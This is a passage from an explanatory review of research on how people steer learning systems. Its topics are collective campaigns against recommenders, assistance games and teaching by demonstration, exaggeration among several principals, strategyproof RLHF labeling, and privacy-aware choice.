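These results are for one group campaigning alone. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the resume experiment with two groups, each inserting a different character every 20 words to get resumes into a different job category. Alone, each group succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time. Together, their success could fall to about 25 percent, because the software that prepares text for the model had treated the two unfamiliar characters as identical,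 so the groups were unknowingly sending contradictory signals. With another pair of characters, which the software treated as distinct, a second group sometimes helped.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10, 20 or 50 people who changed their ratings of ten films to the highest or lowest score. Two groups promoting films helped each other, as did two groups demoting them. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even when the researchers chose groups with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how alike its members were.

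Groups may therefore fail for reasons they can't see. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on a group's influence over a classifier. A group can calculate these bounds with only partial knowledge of the other groups' sizes and strategies, which gives it some help with planning.

### Brigading and data poisoning

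Algorithmic collective action uses much the same methods as vote brigading, in which a group floods an item with votes, often to bury it, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their strategies are technically closest to poisoning and to "shilling", the use of fake profiles and ratings to push a product.

They defend the difference by noting that their participants are real users who make a single change to a real playlist, a limit they call an authenticity constraint, and that other people's recommendations hardly suffer. Karan and colleagues object to calling one side "attackers" and the other "defenders" because those terms assume that the system is good for everyone and deserves protection, when it may be biased or serve its users badly. They don't claim that every campaign is beneficial.

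Critics can answer that real users may still do harm, as they did when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* describes users who pool their data as a "cartel" and calls for algorithms to follow the majority interests of consumers. A campaign for a minority may not serve those interests. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner themselves warn that popular artists, or one person with many playlists, could use their method. If 60 playlists are enough, a record label could run a campaign without any fans. The number of recommendations is also limited, so a promoted song takes its places from other songs. The loss from one campaign is easy to overlook, but thousands of campaigns could push artists without organized fans out of the recommendations.

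The authenticity constraint is therefore a weak test, since a brigade of real people with one vote each would pass it. A better test is the effect on everyone else. In the poetry example, a rating of 0.8 gives nine readers a book they like and leaves nobody worse off, whereas a campaign to bury the poetry book would take it away from the only people who want it. But this test requires knowing what people really like, and the platform doesn't know that either. In its records, both campaigns appear as many people suddenly rating a book they had ignored, so a filter that removes coordinated ratings could easily stop both.

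## One person teaching one assistant

One person can steer what a personal assistant learns, while steering a recommender that serves millions of people takes a group. If the assistant's only aim is to help that person, they have no reason to mislead it. For example, someone might show a new kitchen robot where the spare coffee is on a morning when they don't need any. This steers what the robot learns without deceiving anyone.

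### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this situation into a formal model. In an *assistance game*, a machine tries to serve human preferences that it doesn't know and must learn from human actions. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance draws the human's preferences, θ, from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the result.
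2. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

If the human wants coffee, the machine is rewarded when the human gets coffee, but it doesn't adopt the human's preference as its own. Teaching and learning both raise this shared reward, so nobody has to tell the human to teach or the machine to learn.

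Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no machine were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games acting this way is not the best way to teach the machine, even when it is designed to expect such behavior. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes more alone. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

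| Person makes | Value now | Robot then makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

A robot that expects people to make what they like best infers from two staples that θ is somewhere below one-half, and therefore makes only staples. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they are exactly indifferent. Anyone with θ between about 0.45 and 0.55 does best by making one of each, because the robot then makes the batch they would have chosen, even if its inference is slightly wrong. The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one, people with stronger preferences do best by making what they like.

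### A detour worth taking

Demonstrations can also reveal rewards that are too far away to be worth collecting at the time. Suppose a person leads a robot across a small grid to a gold square and loses 1 point for each step. Two blue squares lie three rows above the direct route, so visiting both takes six extra steps. Each blue square is worth either 2 points or nothing, and the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.25 to its being worth 2. Later, the robot will cross a larger grid alone and pass five pairs of blue squares, and visiting each pair will take only two extra steps.

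Even if blue squares are valuable, the person loses 6 points by taking the detour and earns 4, so someone who ignores the robot's learning walks straight to the gold square whatever the blue ones are worth. The robot learns almost nothing from this and later skips all five pairs, each of which would have brought a net gain of 2 points.

Now suppose the person takes the detour. The robot assumes that people occasionally make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer. It expects a detour 12 percent of the time if blue squares are valuable, when the loss is 2 points, and 0.25 percent of the time if they are worthless, when the loss is 6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are valuable becomes

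> (0.25 × 0.12) ÷ (0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.0025) = 0.94

The robot then collects all five pairs. The person has given up 2 points and gained 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar task in simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, then the robot started from a random square and worked alone. In one example, a simulated person who acted for immediate reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. One who acted to teach the robot visited both good areas, and the robot's map of rewards was much closer to the truth.

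Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, teaching beat ordinary demonstration on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true preferences. The robot did best when it expected the person to be fairly competent but not perfect. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from the person's actions, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many sets of preferences that lead to the same perfect path.

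*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster way to solve such games, which made larger problems solvable. In these problems, the human again taught, and the robot did better when it interpreted the human's actions as teaching. The humans in both papers were simulated, so these results show what good teaching can achieve, but not whether people teach this way.

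### What people do when they are showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, ran two experiments on whether people act differently when showing someone a task than when just doing it, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other half earned a bonus based on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but didn't know the goal. For two of the goals, people showing a partner approached from the side that best distinguished the goal from the others in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

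In the second experiment, tiles were orange, purple or cyan, and each color was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Participants knew which colors were safe. Some were told that another person would watch their moves and then use what that person had learned on a different grid. These participants visited a wider variety of safe colors and often went back and forth over them. On average, they returned to already visited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the true rewards better from the participants who expected to be watched, even though it assumed that people were only doing the task.

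Participants lost only time by taking extra steps on safe tiles, and the two groups earned about the same number of points, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to teach. The learners were also supposed to be people, and participants might teach a machine differently.

### Reading a person who may or may not be teaching

If people sometimes teach, a robot has to decide how to interpret their actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two kinds of person and two kinds of robot. A *literal* person just does the task, like the naive users of earlier sections, and a literal robot assumes that people are literal. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people are pedagogic.

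One of their examples is a robot that watches someone walk past a lawn and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If it isn't, both use the pavement. Suppose 80 out of 100 lawns allow walking. The table shows how many lawns the robot guesses correctly.

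| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80 | 80 |
| Pedagogic robot | 60 | 100 |

When a person chooses the pavement, the pedagogic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden. This is right if the person is teaching, but wrong for the 40 lawns where a literal person could have used the grass and happened not to. The literal robot infers too little from a teacher's choice of pavement, but that mistake is less serious here.

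Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in any game with a shared payoff, although some of the results may be equal:

> pedagogic robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, literal person ≥ pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof has one step for each inequality. The pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic person, so the literal robot can't do better with that person. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because that is the aim of teaching. The literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with that person. A robot that is unsure which kind of person it has therefore risks less by reading people literally, at least when it compares the two possible mismatches. The ranking doesn't determine what the robot should do if it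 has good reason to think that most people are teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the colored-tile data from Ho and colleagues. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. More surprisingly, even with people who were showing the task, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not significant.

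One reason is that not everyone told to teach does it the way the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of participants who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those who were demonstrating it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in this simulation, so real people must also differ from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

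Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A model can predict people's actions better but be worse for inferring their preferences. For example, it might predict common actions well but treat the most ambiguous action as equally likely under every preference, so the robot learns nothing about preferences from that action. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, object to assuming that everyone uses the same strategy, since the same action can mean several things.

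### When a literal robot can't be corrected

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) argue that literal reading has a drawback that average accuracy doesn't measure. Their robot helps a person build one of two four-block shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs a block at the side next.

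Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 that the person wants the other shape, and the person places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the L would have done this half the time, so it raises the probability only to 0.4. It then puts the last block on top, completing an L. If the person had started with the top, the robot would have added the side block and still completed an L. Whenever the initial probability is below one-third, no move the person can make at this point will get them the other shape.

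A robot that expects a person to teach it can infer their goal even from an action that fits more than one. Someone who wants an L can make that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot can conclude that a block at the side means the other shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this kind of inference is optimal in a class of games where one action can reveal the goal, and argue that it makes the robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate.

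Expecting people to teach can still make the robot less accurate. If everyone in this example is literal, half of those who want an L will start at the side, and the robot that expects teaching will build the wrong shape for them. It will be right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a literal robot that always builds an L. Which robot is better depends on whether it is worse to misread casual users more often or to leave a determined user no way to correct the robot.

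### Assistants that work with real people

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then uses those predictions to search for helpful actions.

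Its model of people combines planning with imitation of real players. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included an expert human helper. Models based on the assumption that people maximize their reward predicted real players poorly. Because the model learns from these recordings, the researchers don't have to decide in advance whether people are literal or pedagogic, although Milli and Dragan's warning about prediction and inference still applies.

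In a study with real players, each participant built the same house alone and with three different helpers. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The new assistant also significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones itself. Breaking a block repairs the house and teaches the assistant, but the study did not test whether participants broke blocks in order to teach it.

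Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, treating messages as the actions and the user's unstated task as the hidden goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a conversational assistance game in which the assistant weighs the benefit of a clarifying question against the burden of asking it. People have less need to hint at what they want when the assistant asks good questions.

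People and assistants also have to come to agree on what each signal means. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives each side a procedure for learning these meanings over many rounds. In the long run, the procedures guarantee the pair about 63 percent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share. The human's procedure seldom changes strategy, while the assistant's adapts quickly, which suggests that a consistent teacher is easier to learn from. But the guarantee applies only if the human follows the prescribed procedure, which few people would do.

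### Teaching a chatbot that remembers

Chatbots with memory let people teach an assistant in ordinary language. OpenAI's help page told users they could "teach ChatGPT something new by simply saying it", according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026). But only 4.64 percent of the 7,051 memory updates in that study followed a direct command from the user, and ChatGPT made the rest automatically from the conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT initiated 96 percent of memory entries without a detected command, and concluded that users influence its memory mainly through what they talk about.

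These figures don't show how often people change what they say to steer the memory, and neither study measured it. Someone who mentions their nut allergy while asking for a recipe, hoping that ChatGPT will remember it, has given no command, so the update would count as automatic. Someone asking for vegan recipes for a guest might add that they eat meat themselves, so that ChatGPT doesn't conclude they're vegan. Others might leave out a health problem or use a separate account.

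Some evidence suggests that people want more control over what a chatbot remembers. Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), who built their own chatbots to talk to about their feelings, wanted to decide which conversations the chatbot would use later. One suggested a way to block certain memories temporarily and restore them when they felt ready. Wanting this control doesn't show that they held anything back from the chatbot.

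A chatbot with memory also fits the assistance game less well than the Minecraft helper does, because the company that runs it may have other aims, such as keeping people subscribed. In the game, the assistant serves only one person. If a couple share an assistant and disagree about how warm the house should be, each may gain by exaggerating, and a signal that helps one of them can hurt the other.

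## Several people teaching one assistant

Suppose the couple each set the heating when home alone, and their assistant learns from these settings to choose the temperature when both are home. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models such situations formally. A *principal* is a human whose preferences an assistant should serve, and a *multi-principal assistance game* has several of them. The machine tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs, but each principal cares only about their own, so each demonstration is also an attempt to influence the compromise.

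### How far to exaggerate

Measure warmth on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the assistant chooses the average of the settings it has seen. You would like 0.6, and your partner shows 0.2. If you show 0.6, the assistant chooses 0.4. To get 0.6, you have to show 1.0. With *N* people, the rule is

> best demonstration = *N* × (your target) − (sum of what the others show)

A second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), derives this rule for a widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning. The method describes behavior by counting its features, such as how long someone spends on each kind of terrain, and pools everyone's demonstrations. At the best fit, the robot's expected feature counts equal the average of the demonstrators' counts. A strategic person therefore picks the demonstration whose counts are closest to those the formula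 gives.

The formula can give a value that you can't show. If nine other people each show 0.2, you would have to show 10 × 0.6 − 1.8 = 4.2. The most you can show is 1.0, which raises the average only from 0.24 to 0.28.

In the couple's case, suppose each person's loss is the squared distance between the assistant's choice and their own target.

| Who exaggerates | You show | Your partner shows | Assistant chooses | Total loss |
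|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Only you | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The last row is an equilibrium, much like the one among the restaurant raters who all gave a 1 or a 10. The result favors you because your partner's target is closer to the end of the scale, so your partner has less room to exaggerate.

### The gridworld experiment

In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested exaggeration in a simulation with two people and a robot on a 5-by-6 grid. Each person gave the robot one demonstration of up to 40 steps. The squares had three features, which the second person valued at 0.9, 1 and 0. The first person always acted honestly. The researchers searched for the second person's best path, counting both the reward along the way and the path's influence on the robot.

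The second person did best by being honest when the first person valued only the first feature, but did better with a distorted path when the first person valued only the third feature, which was worthless to the second. This is probably because the two people wanted nearly the same thing in the first case, so the second person would have gained little by pulling the robot away from the compromise.

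Fickinger and colleagues also prove that a computer can find the best distortion in a reasonable time even for large problems, and conclude that computational difficulty won't protect a learner from manipulation. But their method requires knowing how the learner works and what everyone else has shown. A person who misjudges the others' demonstrations may overshoot. If your partner had actually shown 0.6, your 1.0 would produce 0.8, which is too warm for both of you.

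### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

A better learning rule may not remove the incentive to exaggerate. A *straightforward mechanism* is a rule under which each person has a best action whatever the others do, so no one gains by guessing what the others will do. In 1978, Allan Gibbard proved that very few such rules exist for collective decisions, even when the rules can use chance.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem by treating each demonstration as a ballot and the robot's behavior as the result of the election. If people's preferences can take any form and they care only about the result, every straightforward rule is a random mixture of two kinds:

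- rules that allow only two possible outcomes
- rules that let one person choose from a fixed menu, whose items may themselves be lotteries

The couple's assistant could toss a coin and adopt the winner's setting. Neither partner would then gain by exaggerating, since an exaggerated setting is worse for the person who wins. But the assistant would choose either 0.2 or 0.6, never the compromise of 0.4. The total loss would be 0.16, the same as when one partner exaggerates and the other does not.

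The theorem does not rule out honest behavior in every case. In the heating example, it is reasonable to assume that everyone prefers temperatures closer to their ideal. With three people in the house, the assistant could use the median setting, which removes the incentive to exaggerate, as it did for the restaurant ratings. Payments can also make honesty worthwhile in some cases. Fickinger and colleagues set both options aside because many real tasks have several good solutions with worse ones in between, and because they did not want people to have to pay the machine.

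### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to converse from Twitter users' messages, as their real-world example. Within 24 hours of its release, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues point out that Tay learned from people who knew they were training it, rather than from ordinary conversations. Its makers wanted it to imitate a normal person, but its users mainly wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted that entertainment to be offensive.

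The pranksters sent Tay many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues compare these to exaggerated demonstrations, such as showing 1.0 to get 0.6. The comparison is loose, because the pranksters may have wanted Tay to be as offensive as their messages. If so, they were demonstrating what they wanted, and the harm came from giving them so much influence.

### Demonstrations with consequences

The couple have a reason to be honest that the calculation has left out so far. Someone who sets the heating to 1.0 on a day alone has to sit in an overheated house. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism *collegial* if people get a sufficient share of their rewards through their own actions. They give each person the objective

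> β × (reward from one's own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's behavior)

where β is the weight on one's own result. If losses are again squared distances and you show *x* while your partner shows 0.2, you minimize

> β(*x* − 0.6)² + ((*x* + 0.2)/2 − 0.6)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

> *x* = (0.5 + 1.2β) ÷ (0.5 + 2β)

You show 1.0 if β is 0, 0.68 if it is 1, and 0.61 if it is 10. If your partner is also strategic and β is 1 for both of you, you show 0.7 and your partner shows 0.1. The exaggerations cancel, so the average is 0.4, the same as if both of you had been honest. This happens whenever both people have the same β and the ends of the scale don't limit either of them, which in this example requires a β of at least one-half.

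In practice, β may be small. The earlier paper notes that people give their demonstrations more weight when they provide more of them, and less when the robot will act more often. People therefore gain more from distorting what they teach an assistant if it will work longer without supervision. For example, if you set the heating for 30 days and the assistant then runs it for 300, β is about 0.1 and you would show 0.89.

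Fickinger and colleagues apply the same idea to Tay, suggesting that it would have avoided its problem by learning from people's work accounts, where swearing has worse consequences. This would probably have deterred the pranksters, but it differs from the heating example, in which the setting people find most comfortable also shows their true preference. People avoid jokes at work that they would enjoy hearing from a chatbot, so their work accounts would show what their employers tolerate and be a poor guide to what they want.

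### How much weight is enough?

Fickinger and colleagues also state that if rewards are whole numbers between 0 and *M*, every mechanism is straightforward once β is greater than *M*. In a one-step task, this holds because demonstrating anything but a favorite lowers a person's payoff by at least β, while the robot's choice can change it by at most *M*. If two options tie for favorite, a person may still choose between them strategically, but either choice is truthful.

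However, Fickinger and colleagues define *M* as the largest reward for a single step. In a task with *T* steps, the robot's behavior can change a person's payoff by as much as *T* × *M*, while distorting a demonstration may still reduce the person's reward by only 1. The argument then holds only if β is greater than *T* × *M*. In a 40-step task with rewards of 0 or 1, β must be above 40 instead of above 1.

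When rewards can be fractions, the bound becomes β > *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between any person's highest and second-highest rewards. If one person's favorite is worth 1 and their second choice 0.99, β must exceed 100, even if everyone else has clear preferences. On a continuous scale such as a heating dial, the gap can be arbitrarily small, so no β is high enough. This is why you still exaggerate slightly in the heating example when β is 10.

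When a person likes two options almost equally, the bound is useless as a guarantee, but the dishonesty isn't always serious. Someone who swaps the two options misleads the robot very little about what they like.

In a later version of the gridworld simulation, the second person became honest when β rose above about 100, and the total payoff increased significantly. This threshold can't be compared directly with the bounds, because the simulation measured the person's stake in the robot's behavior as a squared distance between feature counts.

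### Voting by doing

A vote among three people shows how much effect a moderate β can have. Suppose three housemates each vote for one of three dinners. The dinner with the most votes wins, and they draw lots to break a tie. You value the dinners at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and the other two housemates have voted for your second and third choices. Voting for your favorite produces a three-way tie, which is worth one-third to you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.45.

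Now suppose you vote for a dish by eating it tonight, and all three of you eat the winning dish tomorrow. If both nights matter equally, β is 1. By switching to your second choice, you lose 0.05 tonight and gain about 0.12 tomorrow, so you still switch. If you valued the dinners at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, you would lose 0.2 tonight by switching and gain about 0.07 tomorrow, so you would vote for your favorite.

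Fickinger and colleagues calculated how often people could gain by switching if each person's three values add up to 1 and every combination is equally likely. A person could gain by switching in one-third of combinations when β is 0, and in one-ninth when β is 1. The same geometric calculation gives a share of 1 ÷ (3(1 + 2β)) for any β. The share falls to 1.6 percent when β is 10 but never reaches zero. The earlier paper gives the reduction from β = 0 to β = 1 as one-ninth, but the difference between these figures is two-ninths.

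A robot can also raise β by giving people more turns. In the earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues let each person choose *T* times, count that person's most frequent choice as their vote, and then have the robot act once. To change their vote, a person must choose something other than their favorite about half the time. If no option is worth more than *C*, and everyone's favorite beats their second choice by more than ε, honesty is the best strategy once *T* exceeds 2*C*/ε. With a maximum value of 1 and a gap of 0.1, each person needs more than 20 turns for a single action by the robot.

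### What honest first choices leave unknown

Even if everyone honestly demonstrates their favorite option, the robot may not learn enough to find a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues show this with a *bandit apprentice game*, in which people choose from a fixed set of options and each person knows how much every option is worth to them. In each round, the robot either chooses an option itself or lets one person choose. It sees that person's choice but not their payoff.

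If one person always picks their favorite, the robot needs to watch only once, but this may fail with two people. Suppose one housemate values Thai food, pizza and curry at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The robot sees the first choose Thai food and the second choose curry. Pizza would give them a total of 0.8, while either favorite gives only 0.6, so a robot that settles on a favorite loses 0.2 every time it acts. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for some preferences, a robot that first watches and then settles on one option keeps losing value at a constant rate.

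They therefore propose a mechanism that gets people to reveal more than their favorite option. The robot lets everyone choose in turn, but carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. To keep getting something they value, people have to move on to their second choice, then their third. An option earns 1 point for being a person's first choice, 1/2 point for being their second, and 1/3 point for being their third. The robot may stop after any round and pick an option at random, with a one-half chance overall that it stops early. If it doesn't, it draws the final option with probabilities proportional to the points.

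People have no reason to misstate their ranking in that final draw, because moving a favorite down the list only lowers its chance of being chosen. The draw is one of the mixtures that Gibbard's theorem allows. It amounts to choosing a person at random and then choosing one of that person's options, with higher-ranked options more likely.

The mechanism learns how people rank the options but not how strongly they feel. The two housemates would give the same rankings if each valued pizza at only 0.1 and their favorite at 0.9, and then pizza would be a poor compromise. In the original example, the mechanism picks pizza about 30 percent of the time, slightly less often than a random choice would. Fickinger and colleagues' worst-case guarantee is that, with *K* options, the best possible total exceeds the total the mechanism achieves on average by a factor of at most a constant times √(*K* log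 *K*).

### Labelers who want a different chatbot

Many people also teach one assistant when companies train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Labelers compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Theorists have recently studied what happens if labelers care how the finished model behaves and choose their labels to influence it.

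*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a labeler can gain by pretending to dislike something. The table uses the numbers from one of the paper's examples, but the descriptions are invented. One labeler cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. The developer estimates how much each labeler values each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

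| | Balanced answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the labeler who wants detail | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the labeler who wants warmth | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the developer then sees | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first labeler gets the detailed answer by pretending to dislike warmth, and gains 0.25 while the other loses 0.50. A similar pretense works against a method that tries to protect the worst-off labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which a single strategic labeler makes the result almost as bad as it can be by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

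A method that makes honesty every labeler's best strategy can serve the labelers poorly as a group. Using Gibbard's work, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit for *k* labelers, or 1 percent with 100 labelers. This can happen if the method always follows one labeler and the other 99 get almost nothing from that labeler's favorite.

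Their remedy again uses a median. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median weight for every feature, and guards against the worst plausible estimates to allow for uncertainty. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy, provided the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler roughly halves the bound on what anyone can gain by lying.

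Kleine Buening and colleagues state that this method approaches the best possible total as labelers and comparisons increase. But their proof relies on the median of many labelers' weights approaching the average, which doesn't happen when opinions are lopsided. If 60 percent of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −5, the median is 1 and the average is −1.4. The method would then maximize that feature even though it does more harm than good, however many labelers there are.

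### Counting votes instead of measuring strength

Ordinary RLHF pools all comparisons without recording who made them, which may make it harder to manipulate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained this way has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery that picks a labeler at random for each question and follows that labeler's choice. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by choosing the other one.

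Real labelers don't always choose the answer they prefer. A labeler with a slight preference for one answer might choose it 60 percent of the time. If one labeler out of ten always chose it instead, the model would use that answer four percentage points more often. Whether this counts as exaggeration is debatable, since the labeler never chooses the answer they like less, but it hides how weak the preference was.

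The lottery ignores strength of preference even when labelers are perfectly consistent. A large majority that barely cares can outvote a few people who would suffer badly, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit. But they found only limited losses when they applied a random-labeler rule to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen its answers at random.

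The result assumes that the model chooses between two answers and that it gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. The incentive to lie can return when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that RLHF can then act like a Borda count, a voting system in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose two labelers both rank answer C last, but one prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A. If both are honest, A and B tie. The first labeler can break the tie in A's favor by claiming that C is better than B.

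Other proposals pay labelers for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that compare people's answers and set payments that make truthful answers worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. A payment would also have to outweigh whatever the labeler hopes to gain from a different model, and the developer doesn't know how much that is.

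### Experiments with people

No published experiment appears to have tested the predictions of multi-principal assistance games with real people. The closest test of the distortion formula is a study of public budgets. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), groups of five divided a fixed budget among three projects. Under one rule, the group's decision was the average of the five proposals. Participants tended to make extreme proposals when they could easily see that this would help them, as the formula predicts. They did so less when the best strategy was harder to work out.

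Other groups used the median proposal for each project, with the three amounts scaled to fit the budget. Scaling made it possible to gain by misreporting in some cases, but no participant managed to do so. Participants also proposed what they really wanted more often than under the averaging rule, and the decisions produced higher total welfare. Most people may therefore be unable to find a strategy that a computer finds quickly, which would make manipulation less of a threat than Fickinger and colleagues' proof suggests.

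People change their behavior when they know an AI system will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which participants decided whether to accept proposed splits of a sum of money. Participants who were training an AI changed their decisions to teach it the behavior they wanted. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. These studies support the idea of teaching by example, but they didn't measure how people compete for influence over a shared learner.

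An experiment with shared training suggests a motive that the theory leaves out. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval had participants make 30 choices about dividing money with another person. An algorithm learned from these choices and made one more decision, which determined about half of the pair's earnings. When their own choices were the only training data, participants took the selfish option in 66 percent of the cases where the two people's interests conflicted. The share was 80 percent both when one other person's choices counted equally and when the data included choices by 99 others.

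The difference doesn't seem to arise because participants had less influence over their own later earnings. Participants who alone trained an algorithm that decided for a different pair were selfish 69 percent of the time, although they gained nothing from how they trained it. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people behaved more selfishly because they felt less responsible for the result. Each group had only about 30 decision-makers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the explanation is right, a shared assistant could learn more selfish preferences than a personal one would from the same people, even if none of them was trying to steer it.

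## How a learner should read behavior aimed at it

A user may skip a video because they dislike it, or because they like it but don't want a feed full of similar ones. A learner that allows for both possibilities needs some way to tell which is true, and the user's other choices may not provide one.

### Why choices alone may reveal nothing

*The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) describes a person, Alice, who knows that a company is recording her choices. She cares about both what she chooses and what the company will conclude from it. If she picks one political blog out of three, she expects the company to conclude that she prefers it to the other two.

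Suppose a user picks blog *b* from *a*, *b* and *c*. Blog *b* may be her favorite, or she may prefer *a* but not want to be seen preferring it. For example, *a* might be worth 3 to her and *b* only 2, but being seen to prefer *a* would reduce its value by 2, while being seen to prefer *b* would not reduce its value at all. Choosing *a* would then be worth 1, so she picks *b*. She could also pick *b* for the same reason if *c* were her favorite.

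Cummings and colleagues add the restrictions that Alice always prefers to reveal less about herself and that her ranking of the blogs stays the same whatever the company learns. They prove that even with these restrictions, any set of choices still fits any ranking, no matter which menus the company offers her. Alice's concern for privacy can even explain her choosing *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, which would normally rule out a consistent ranking.

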